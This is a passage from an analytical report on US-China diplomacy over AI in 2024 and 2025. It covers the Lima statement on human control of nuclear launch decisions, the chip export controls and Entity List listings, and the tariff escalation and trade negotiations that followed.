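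Washington could still support the resolution without issuing more chip licences, because it was not binding and did not mention the American controls. Bloomberg (2024) called it "largely symbolic" and part of a "tug of war" over leadership in AI. Each government got international support for the subject it preferred, which was safe and trustworthy systems for the United States and access for developing countries for China. No public document shows that they arranged this as an exchange, but at Lima both presidents cited their co-sponsorship of each other's resolutions as something to build on.

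### The suspension of arms control talks

On 17 July, two weeks after the Chinese resolution passed, China suspended separate talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation. The two governments had met in Washington in November 2023, and the Americans wanted a second round. Lin Jian, the foreign ministry's spokesman, announced that China would "hold off" discussing one because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. He said the sales had damaged the political atmosphere and that Washington must respect China's "core interests" if it wanted such exchanges.

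*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages for Taiwan, worth a little over $1 billion in total, that Washington had approved or announced since the November meeting. They included military electronics, parts for F-16 fighters, drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking. Approved sales do not always lead to contracts or deliveries. The State Department replied that China's decision "undermines strategic stability" and increased the risk of an arms race.

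At the same briefing, a reporter asked Lin about American plans to press Japan and the Netherlands to further restrict their chip trade with China. He called American policy a malicious attempt to "block and suppress" China's semiconductor industry and urged other countries to resist coercion (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). But he did not suspend any talks over the chip controls or say that the AI dialogue depended on a change in American policy.

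This is good evidence that China treated the two grievances differently in mid-2024. It suspended a dialogue and publicly gave Taiwan as the reason, but over chips it protested and kept talking. Taiwan may not have been the only reason for the suspension, though. American officials said China had already been avoiding another round, and Campbell's remarks suggest that it did not want to discuss the size of its arsenal anyway, so it may have had little to lose by suspending the dialogue.

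The request about AI and nuclear command remained open after the suspension. It did not require China to count, limit or reveal any weapons, and the two governments later presented the issue as part of their work on AI. The Edge Malaysia (2024) quotes an unnamed American official who said during Sullivan's visit to Beijing in late August that nuclear discussions were moving in "fits and starts". The official said China had signalled some willingness to start "nibbling around the margins of arms control" but had done little to follow through.

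### Sullivan's visit to Beijing

Sullivan was in China from 27 to 29 August and held about 14 hours of meetings, including with Xi, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and a senior general, Zhang Youxia. According to the Chinese account of his talks with Wang, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, the two sides agreed to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue. Sullivan was more cautious, mentioning "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" in the American Presidency Project's *National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's News Conference in Beijing, China* (2024). Neither side gave a date for the second round.

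In the same Chinese account, Wang told the United States to stop its "economic and technological suppression" of China, but the ministry did not make the second round conditional on this demand. The American summary also covers both AI and technology restrictions. According to the American Presidency Project's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting* (2024), the two men discussed next steps on AI safety, and Sullivan said that Washington would keep acting to stop others from using advanced American technology against its security.

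When a reporter asked about the discussion of technology restrictions, Sullivan described "a vigorous give-and-take" in which he explained the "small yard, high fence" policy and complained about China's own economic measures. He declined to describe the Chinese position beyond saying that it was consistent with Beijing's public statements. If that is accurate, Chinese officials maintained their objections to the controls in private while they discussed AI safety.

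Sullivan did not mention the nuclear proposal at the news conference, and neither summary refers to it, but it was already under negotiation. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalls that the statement took "more than a year of negotiation", which puts the start in 2023, around the time of the Woodside meeting or earlier. There is no public record of what he and Wang said about it in Beijing. Keeping quiet would have suited both of them, since an open American campaign could have made agreement look like a Chinese concession.

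### China's refusal in Seoul

Twelve days after Sullivan's news conference, China declined to endorse the "Blueprint for Action", which contained a stronger version of the same principle. The blueprint was the closing document of a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which South Korea hosted on 9 and 10 September. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* reports that 96 countries attended. Of these, 61 endorsed the blueprint, including the United States, and about 30 did not.

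The blueprint was not legally binding. It called for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" (REAIM, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, 2024). "Informing" covers the intelligence, warnings and advice that reach a leader before the decision, and "executing" covers what happens afterwards.

China's reasons are unknown. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* notes that China had endorsed a more modest "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, so it did not object to the forum as such. Asked about the Seoul summit the day after it ended, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, did not mention the refusal. She said that China favoured a "prudent and responsible attitude" to AI and would remain constructive, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry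 Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024).

The nuclear passage may not have been the obstacle, since China could have objected to any of the blueprint's twenty paragraphs. One called for "robust control and security measures" to keep irresponsible actors from acquiring harmful military AI. It added that these measures should not undermine fair access to civilian AI, but Chinese officials could still have read it as support for export controls. Another acknowledged the American-backed declaration on military AI, which China had not joined. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

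### The texts from Lima

The presidents did not sign a joint document in Lima. Each government published its own account, with a nearly identical sentence on nuclear weapons. China published both a main readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces alongside the American one, and a separate overview by the foreign ministry's spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024).

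| Subject | American readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed" the need for human control | Presidents "stressed" the need for human control | Presidents "affirmed" the need for human control |
| Military AI | Careful thought about risks, and "prudent and responsible" development | Not mentioned | Serious thought about risks, and a "prudent and responsible attitude" |
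| AI risks in general | Address the risks and improve safety | Not mentioned | Deal with the risks and make AI safer |
| Cooperation | International cooperation, and AI for the good of all | The same | The same |

All three texts give the nuclear principle in the same terms, apart from the verb, so the two governments had clearly agreed on the wording. China included the sentence on military AI and the general references to risk and safety in its overview but left them out of its main readout. This fits what Chhabra had said in June about Chinese officials' reluctance to put risk first. The sentence on military AI uses the words "prudent and responsible", as Mao had after Seoul, which suggests that both sides helped draft it.

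### What the statement covers

Both presidents accepted that a human must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. On a plain reading, that rules out a system that decides on its own to launch, including one designed to retaliate after the country's leaders are dead. The sentence does not mention AI, but it appears in the passage on AI in all three texts. The commitment is political and has no legal force, and a government that broke it would face only the embarrassment of contradicting its public position.

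Neither government defined "human control". A president who spends hours questioning several advisers has control of a decision, but it is less clear whether an officer with two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation does, and the statement does not settle the question.

The Lima sentence's largest omission is early warning. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a leader who believed the report ordered a launch, the launch would comply with the sentence because a human had made the decision, even though a machine's error led to it. The Seoul wording would at least have required human involvement in producing the warning. Sullivan's earlier formula, which referred to command and control, would also have covered more than the text the presidents adopted. It is not known whether China negotiated for weaker language or the Americans chose to ask for less.

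The two governments also did not agree on any means of verification, such as inspections, exchanges of technical information or reports on their command systems. Sullivan acknowledges that counting algorithms and discovering what each can do is much harder than counting missiles and warheads, which have detectable signatures. An outsider could inspect a missile silo without learning whether software elsewhere could trigger a launch.

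The sentence on nuclear weapons does not apply to conventional weapons, such as a drone that selects and attacks a target by itself. The separate sentence on military AI could cover them, but it prohibits nothing. Conventional uses of AI can also affect nuclear stability. The Washington Times cites testimony to a US congressional commission that AI could process enough sensor data to track mobile missiles and submarines, which countries rely on to survive a first strike. Chinese military writers have worried that AI could weaken their country's nuclear forces in this way. A government could use AI for such tracking without violating the statement.

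According to the same newspaper, the United States wanted the talks to produce an agreed hierarchy of military AI risks, an exchange of information on testing, and a commitment on nuclear command. It obtained only part of the commitment on nuclear command.

### Xi's complaint about technology restrictions

Xi raised the American controls in his opening remarks in Lima. According to the overview by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said that nobody should take away or disregard the Chinese people's right to develop. He rejected the "small yard, high fences" approach as unworthy of a major country, and said that Washington should not use national security as "a pretext for malicious moves to constrain and contain other countries". The ministry listed these comments under the heading of American suppression of China's trade and technology.

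The main Chinese readout went further by listing the right to development among four "red lines" that the United States must not challenge. The other three were Taiwan, democracy and human rights, and China's political system. The overview traces these red lines to a meeting in 2022, so they were not a response to any recent measure. China had suspended talks in July over Taiwan alone, even though the list makes development sound equally important.

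Biden did not change his position. According to the White House, he said the United States would continue to take necessary action to protect its advanced technologies "without unduly limiting trade and investment", the same phrase as at Woodside. Sullivan told reporters afterwards that the administration would keep the policy until the end of its term and recommend it to the next one (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He also said there was "nothing surprising" about either president's position. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise judged that Xi's remarks on "small yard, high fence" stayed close to Beijing's standard talking points.

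Xi raised routine objections to the controls but, in the same readout, listed AI among the global challenges on which the two countries should cooperate. Neither published text links the nuclear statement to chips, so the two presidents could affirm it without first settling their dispute over restrictions.

### Why the agreement survived the chip dispute

The statement required no trade concession from either side. That was probably necessary for agreement, because Washington had repeatedly refused to bargain over its controls, but it cannot alone explain why China agreed. Endorsing the Seoul blueprint would also have required no trade concession from China, and China still refused. China also took more than a year to accept the American request, even though it required no trade concession during that time.

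The statement also restated existing policy, though this applies more clearly to the United States, which had made its pledge in 2022. China had made no public pledge, and The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) calls Lima the first time China had taken this position. The commitment probably did not upset any Chinese military plan. Sullivan told reporters he did not believe there was an "imminent risk" of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. But outsiders know little about how China would use AI in nuclear command, so the idea that China was describing what it already did is only a reasonable guess.

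Biden's approaching departure explains the timing of the statement better than its content. Lima was his last meeting with Xi as president, and his officials wanted to finish what they had started at Woodside, but the proposal itself was much older than the election Donald Trump won that month. The American wish for a result also doesn't explain why Xi agreed, since he could have saved the statement for Trump and asked for something in exchange. In its overview, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stressed a smooth transition and China's readiness to work with the next administration, so China may have used a modest agreement to show that it was a reasonable partner. That is an inference from the ministry's language, and Sullivan declined to explain China's decision when reporters asked.

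Sullivan later described a further obstacle. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement between China and the United States would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. If he is right, China did accept a diplomatic drawback in agreeing to the statement, but one unrelated to chips.

In Seoul, China turned down a broad document that also covered the information behind a nuclear decision. Within ten weeks, in Lima, it accepted one sentence about the decision alone. This suggests that the narrow wording mattered a great deal, though the setting had changed too. In Seoul, China would have been one of dozens of countries endorsing a text that the United States supported, whereas in Lima Xi agreed to the principle as Biden's equal. Either the wording or the setting could have made acceptance easier, and both changes were possible only because the Americans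 were willing to settle for so little.

### A symbolic statement?

Scharre's remark about a "low bar", made six months before the Lima statement, anticipated the main criticism of it. Hardly anyone argues that a computer should decide to start a nuclear war. If neither government intended to allow that, their promise changed nothing, and it did not address the more likely danger that AI would mislead the people in charge.

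Sullivan concedes that the statement may look like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", but says there is no such thing with the Chinese government on weighty security matters. He cites the long negotiation and Russia's opposition. These show that the statement was hard to get, but not that it was valuable. Sullivan also has an obvious interest in defending an agreement he helped negotiate.

He made a better argument in Lima, where he told reporters "You need to start somewhere", with basic principles on which the two governments could build. He was less worried about an imminent handover of nuclear weapons to AI than about two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in this field. By that measure the statement accomplished something, because the two presidents settled a point about AI risk while openly disagreeing about chips.

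RSIS (2025) described the Lima statement and the Seoul blueprint as signs of a growing consensus on human control. Governments can appeal to such a norm even without a treaty. But China had accepted only the Lima statement, the narrower of the two, so the consensus did not cover warning systems or the steps that follow a decision to use nuclear weapons.

Sullivan argued that the statement was a foundation, but whether it became one depended on what later officials did with it. When asked in Lima whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it forward, he answered, "No, obviously not." The two governments did not reach a further understanding on military AI until 2026.

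## New controls, listings and tariffs, December 2024 to April 2025

Biden left office on 20 January 2025 without holding the second round of AI talks that the two governments had agreed on in Beijing the previous August. In its last seven weeks, his administration issued several new chip controls and put a leading Chinese AI developer on the Entity List. The Trump administration then listed one of China's best-known AI research institutes, imposed additional tariffs of 145 per cent on Chinese goods and restricted exports of the H20.

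### Plans for a second round

In August 2024, the two sides agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). They never announced a date. They also agreed on a video call between regional military commanders, which took place about two weeks later.

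Washington did not treat the second round of talks as urgent. In the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), a reporter asked what the administration hoped to achieve with China by January. Sullivan named drug control, military communication and "other issues". He did not specify AI in that answer, although earlier that evening he had mentioned work towards another round.

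Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador in Beijing, seemed keener. In September 2024 he said the conversations on AI were at "a very early stage" and asked for deeper ones, particularly on military uses. John Cookson of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, quotes him as hoping that the Chinese "will be ready to meet us". His wording suggests that the Americans were waiting for China, at least on military AI.

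By November, American officials were describing the AI talks mainly as something they had already achieved. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), held three days before the Lima meeting, an official listed "difficult but productive conversations" on AI among the results of Woodside. But the official named only law enforcement and the military when discussing which channels needed to keep working. The Lima readouts, which Pekingnology reproduces, also don't mention the second round of AI talks. The American readout calls for continued use of "diplomatic, military, law enforcement, commercial, and financial channels". AI talks could come under "diplomatic", but neither president publicly asked for another meeting on AI.

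Two days before leaving office, Sullivan said that Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He later told the Los Angeles Times that he had also privately urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Officials may have discussed dates privately, but the public record shows only an agreement in principle. On the day of Trump's inauguration, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), still counted only one round of intergovernmental talks.

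### High-bandwidth memory and 140 listings

On 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the Lima meeting, BIS released another package of chip controls. Its most important new target was high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. AI chips read enormous amounts of data, so a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting, a delay that TPP does not measure.

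BIS therefore set a separate limit for memory: a stack could move no more than 2 gigabytes of data per second for each square millimetre of its area. Every stack then in production exceeded that limit. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, made most of the world's supply, so BIS also claimed jurisdiction over memory that foreign factories produced with American technology.

The memory limit did not apply to stacks already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China with its fast memory attached, while Huawei and other Chinese designers needed a licence to buy similar memory for their own chips.

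The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists the rest of the package. BIS restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and extended its controls to some foreign-made equipment containing even one American chip. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and modified 14 existing entries. The additions were chip plants, toolmakers and the investment companies that financed them, whereas most of the earlier AI listings were users of chips.

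BIS said its two main objectives were to slow China's development of advanced AI that could "change the future of warfare" and to impair China's efforts to build its own chip industry. The second objective gave Beijing's containment argument some support, because a domestic chip industry would supply phones and cars as well as weapons. BIS had anticipated this argument, saying that China's own leaders described chips as critical to military power. It also repeated its 2023 warning that advanced AI models could help make cyberweapons and weapons of mass destruction.

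### China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony

MOFCOM responded the next day by announcing that China would "in principle" no longer permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States (*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46*, 2024, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). Exporters had needed permission to ship gallium and germanium anywhere since 2023. Antimony is used in ammunition, night-vision equipment and flame retardants. MOFCOM also tightened its checks on graphite exports and banned sales of any dual-use goods to American military users.

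In the notice, China also threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passes the listed Chinese materials on to an American buyer. It borrowed this approach from the United States, which had long claimed similar authority over foreign sales of goods made with American technology.

CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* says China had never before aimed mineral controls at the United States alone or used them as a direct response to restrictions on advanced technology. MOFCOM's stated reasons for the ban were national security and international obligations such as non-proliferation. It did not describe the ban as retaliation or mention the chip rule or the AI dialogue.

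The exchange did not stop official talks on other subjects. On 12 December, a US Treasury under secretary, Jay Shambaugh, and China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, held the scheduled meeting of their economic working group in Johannesburg, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Seventh Meeting of the Economic Working Group* (2024). In *Trump's Return Scrambles Outlook*, Gupta (2024) wrote that working groups met and produced results throughout the year while the Biden administration "went into regulatory overdrive" on technology.

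An AI meeting would have been harder to separate from the chip dispute, though. Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Their accounts are stronger evidence of this link than the single sentence of protest in the Chinese readout, although they were given two years later. The December package gave Chinese officials much more to complain about at a second round.

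### Three tiers for AI chips

On 13 January 2025, a week before the inauguration, BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo were in the bottom tier, for which BIS continued to refuse most licences. All other countries were in the middle tier, each with a limit on its purchases.

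BIS set this limit at a total of 790 million TPP for each middle-tier country from 2025 through 2027. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The limit was therefore equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s per country. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and data-centre companies could obtain a special status that let them buy more.

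The framework changed little about direct sales to China, which BIS already restricted. It would have affected Chinese companies mainly by making it harder for them to use chips in third countries, whether through subsidiaries, smugglers or rented data centres. BIS also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they largely determine what it can do. The Commerce Department had been considering such limits in the week before the Geneva meeting. In May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

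Beijing's response is recorded in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Guo accused Washington of using export controls to "maliciously suppress China" and of splitting the world into tiers. He said AI should not become "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy". He presented China as speaking for itself and for the countries facing a new limit, most of which were in the middle tier.

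Guo did not mention the AI dialogue. When he described China's work on AI governance, he cited its global initiative, the UN resolution of July 2024 and a group of countries that China had brought together on AI capacity-building. Asked later in the press conference about Biden's record, he credited the two presidents with reviving or creating "over 20 mechanisms of communication", but did not name the one on AI. China had publicly explained its suspension of arms control talks in July 2024, but it made no similar announcement about the AI talks. This is equally consistent with China waiting for Trump and with China having lost interest.

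On 15 January BIS added a rule for the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. They now had to assume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer had ordered it or an approved packaging company could confirm that it was below a certain size. The rule followed a case, reported by Malay Mail (2025), in which a chip that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made for the Chinese company Sophgo ended up illegally in a Huawei AI processor. Also on 15 January, BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List as one of 27 companies, 25 based in China and two in Singapore.

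### Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The January listings also included Zhipu, a large language model developer that had grown out of research at Tsinghua University, and nine organisations linked to it. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), they were listed because they advanced China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". BIS published no evidence for this. American suppliers needed a licence to send Zhipu anything under US jurisdiction, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial.

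Zhipu mattered to safety talks because it had made a formal safety promise alongside American companies. On 21 May 2024, a week after the Geneva meeting, it and fifteen other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul, separate from the September summit on military AI. Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign publicly, according to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*. The signatories, who included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to assess their models for severe risks, to define in advance which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promises were voluntary, but they gave developers in both countries a shared safety standard, which the Geneva talks had not produced.

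In a statement that Geopolitechs translated, Zhipu said the listing "lacks factual basis" and would not materially affect its business. It promised to keep to "the highest safety standards".

On 25 March the Trump administration added about 80 organisations from several countries to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), one of that day's rules, lists the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, for allegedly developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". It also lists six subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese server and cloud company, over supercomputers for military use. BIS extended the academy's licence requirement to certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology, which it had not done for Zhipu. Geopolitechs reported that Zhipu faced the same extension, but Zhipu's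 entries in the published rule do not include it.

The academy had been a meeting place for Chinese and foreign safety researchers. In March 2024 it helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, where scientists including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China agreed on "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. After the listing, the academy said it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety and that its research was open to the public (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). It added, "We are shocked" (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*), and asked the American government to withdraw the decision.

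Neither organisation's safety work disproves the American charge. A laboratory can worry about losing control of its models and also build them for an army, and the Seoul commitments did not prohibit military work. The listings did, however, reduce what Americans could do with two of the Chinese organisations most visibly involved in safety. A listing does not forbid conversation, and published research generally falls outside US export controls. But an American laboratory would probably need a licence to give Zhipu an unpublished tool for testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and it could expect a refusal. Joint testing of that kind was a plausible next step after general talks.

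The listings may also have discouraged other Chinese developers from making similar promises, since signing had not visibly helped Zhipu in Washington. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), published within two days of the listing, predicted that it would affect both business confidence and cooperation.

Chinese and American experts and former officials continued to hold unofficial "Track II" talks, which cannot commit their governments. On 13 and 14 February, a month after the Zhipu listing, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held the twelfth round of their dialogue on AI and international security. CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025) says that nearly 40 people from the two project teams met in Munich. CISS and the Carnegie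 Endowment held another Track II meeting by video on 3 April, one day after Trump announced the largest tariffs yet. It included a session on AI, according to CISS (2025).

### Tariffs of 145 and 125 per cent

Trump imposed the first two tariffs, in February and March, over China's role in supplying fentanyl. He presented the April tariffs as "reciprocal" measures against trade imbalances. All were in addition to the duties Biden had kept or raised.

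| 2025 | Total new US tariff on Chinese goods | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | 10% | 10 or 15% on coal, liquefied gas, oil, farm machinery and some vehicles |
| 4 March | 20% | 10 or 15% on American farm products |
| 2 April (announced) | 54% | 34% on all American goods |
| 8 April | 104% | 84% on all American goods |
| 9 April | 145% | 125% on all American goods |

The final American tariff of 145 per cent combines the 20 per cent imposed over fentanyl with a reciprocal tariff of 125 per cent. China matched the 125 per cent rate on 11 April. An importer of $100 worth of Chinese goods would owe $145 in new duties alone, enough to end much of the trade. China's tariff commission said that American goods could no longer sell in China at such rates and that it would ignore any further increase.

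AI had almost no part in this dispute, and neither government's tariff announcements mentioned the AI dialogue. On the day China announced its final increase, Washington exempted smartphones, computers and semiconductors from the reciprocal tariff, though not from the 20 per cent tariff over fentanyl. But the tariffs affected the relationship much more broadly than the chip rules had, and by mid-April lowering them was the most urgent matter between the two governments.

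### The H20 licence requirement

On 9 April, the day Trump raised the tariff to its peak, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed this on 15 April and said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and related commitments. Its rival AMD faced a similar requirement for the MI308, another chip designed for China.

The government notified Nvidia of the requirement directly and left the public limits unchanged. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below the TPP thresholds, so the government used other tests to restrict it. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed, its chip-to-chip speed, or a combination of the two. BIS had dropped the test for chip-to-chip speed in 2023, and the test for memory speed was new.

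According to Nvidia, the government was concerned that Chinese buyers might use the H20 in a supercomputer or divert it to one. The requirement also closed a gap in the December rule, which had kept high-bandwidth memory from Chinese chip designers but allowed it when attached to an Nvidia processor. The administration reversed its decision three months later, during the trade negotiations.

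## AI chips as a bargaining item in the trade talks, May to December 2025

The two governments began trade negotiations on 10 May 2025 in Geneva, where their AI delegations had met a year earlier. New US tariffs on Chinese goods stood at 145 per cent and new Chinese tariffs on US goods at 125 per cent, and both governments wanted them lowered. Their negotiators met five times before Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

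The two countries had no official forum on AI safety in 2025, and none of the terms they published from these rounds deal with it. Chips, however, came up repeatedly. In 2024 American officials had said that their technology controls were "not up for negotiation", and CSIS's *London Calling* describes the Biden administration's position as keeping export controls "off the table". By July 2025 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was calling the restriction on an Nvidia AI processor a "negotiating chip".

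| Round in 2025 | What the United States gave | What China gave |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 10–11 May | New tariffs cut from 145 to 30 per cent | April tariffs cut from 125 to 10 per cent; a promise to lift non-tariff countermeasures |
| London, 9–10 June | Removal of controls imposed in May on chip-design software, ethane and jet engine parts | Faster licences for rare earths |
| Stockholm, 28–29 July | Longer suspension of tariffs | Longer suspension of tariffs |
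| Madrid, 14–15 September | Commitments on investment | A settlement over the video app TikTok |
| Kuala Lumpur, 25–26 October, confirmed in Busan | One-year suspension of a rule on affiliates of listed companies; a further tariff cut | One-year suspension of new rare earth controls; soybean purchases; action on fentanyl ingredients |

These terms do not include advanced AI chips. Washington reopened sales of the H20 in July and the H200 in December through separate decisions, and the two governments disagree about whether the H20 decision was part of the deal.

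### The Geneva tariff cuts

The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025) reversed most of the April escalation. The United States cancelled the increases of 8 and 9 April, which brought its "reciprocal" tariff back from 125 to 34 per cent, and suspended 24 of those 34 points for 90 days. The remaining 10 per cent and the 20 per cent imposed over fentanyl made a total of 30 per cent. China cut its April tariffs in the same way. It also promised to "suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken since 2 April, but the two sides soon disagreed about which measures this covered.

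The statement also created the trade channel, to be led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China and by Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, for the United States, with lower-level consultations on "relevant economic and trade issues". This remit did not exclude chips, but it did not assign anyone to discuss the risks of AI.

### The Huawei guidance and the rare earth dispute

The truce began to fail within a day, when BIS issued guidance on 13 May about Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably obtained these chips in breach of US export controls, so anyone who used them also risked a violation. Crowell & Moring (2025), a law firm, understood the guidance to cover the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and to bind everyone, not only Americans. On that reading, a Chinese company could break US law by using these chips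 in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release at first said that using the chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US controls. The revised version, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), only alerts companies to "the risks of using PRC advanced computing ICs" (chips). But the formal guidance had referred to risk from the start, as The Star's *China accuses US of undermining trade talks with warnings against Huawei chips* (2025) explains, so the revision changed the public announcement more than the policy.

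On 19 May, MOFCOM also said that the substance of the guidance remained and accused the United States of interfering with how Chinese companies used Chinese chips at home, according to CGTN's *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025). The ministry had already protested through the new trade channel, calling the guidance a serious violation of the Geneva consensus. On 21 May, it threatened anyone who helped carry out the guidance with legal action under China's anti-foreign sanctions law (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

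The choice of channel mattered because the complaint now came from MOFCOM, which licensed rare earth exports. At the AI talks of 2024, the foreign ministry had protested about technology restrictions without MOFCOM in the room, and had neither offered nor threatened anything.

American manufacturers were running short of rare earth magnets. On 4 April, during the tariff escalation, China had begun requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. S&P Global's *Chinese exports of rare earth magnets rebound in July* (2025) puts shipments to the United States at 46 tonnes in May, about 7 per cent of the monthly average for 2024. Carmakers warned of disrupted production.

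Washington considered China's rare-earth licensing a countermeasure that China had promised in Geneva to remove. Geopolitechs' *Why the U.S. Accused China of Breaking the Geneva Deal* reconstructs Beijing's counterargument that the licences applied to buyers in every country, so they were not aimed at the United States, and that China had already lifted its April restrictions on 45 named American organisations. Washington justified its own chip controls as national security measures outside the tariff talks, and China could say the same of its rare-earth controls. A Chinese trade lawyer quoted by Geopolitechs added that the joint statement had no "standstill clause", so neither side had promised not to impose new restrictions.

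China introduced the licences behind the shortage more than five weeks before the Huawei guidance, clearly in response to the tariffs. Michael Hart, head of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, blamed part of the delay on officials still working through a new system. The guidance gave Chinese officials a grievance to set against the American one, and it probably made Beijing less willing to hurry.

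On 30 May Trump wrote that China "HAS TOTALLY VIOLATED ITS AGREEMENT WITH US" (Fortune, 2025). By then the State Department had announced that it would revoke Chinese students' visas, and the Commerce Department had begun restricting exports of chip-design software, jet engine parts, nuclear materials and ethane, a gas used to make plastic. It told suppliers of design software that their products posed an "unacceptable risk" of military use in China. TTNews' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* reports that the Commerce Department imposed some of these measures without informing other agencies usually involved, and that none of the measures seemed intended to last.

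### The London settlement

Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June and agreed to send their negotiators to London. As the talks opened on 9 June, Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, said on television that under the proposed exchange China would release rare earths "in volume" and the United States would ease export controls, including some on semiconductors. Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025) quotes him as excluding the "very, very high end Nvidia stuff", in which he included the H20.

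Bessent was firmer before a Senate subcommittee on 11 June. "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," he said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* (2025). When a senator asked about plans to give China more access to advanced chips, Bessent said the administration had done the opposite by restricting the H20, which he called "a very upper-end chip".

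The governments took until late June to settle the details and never published the text. In MOFCOM's version, quoted by S&P Global (2025), China would approve export applications that met its legal conditions and the United States would cancel "a series of restrictive measures". China kept the licensing system. Profit's *US-China trade truce leaves military-use rare earth issue unresolved* reports that the licences would last six months and that China promised faster approval only to non-military manufacturers. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Washington would lift its measures once rare earths were flowing, according to Fortune (2025).

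Both sides carried out this exchange. The United States removed the controls on design software, ethane and engines in early July, and Chinese magnet shipments to the United States recovered to 619 tonnes that month, close to the 2024 average. The Huawei guidance stayed in force.

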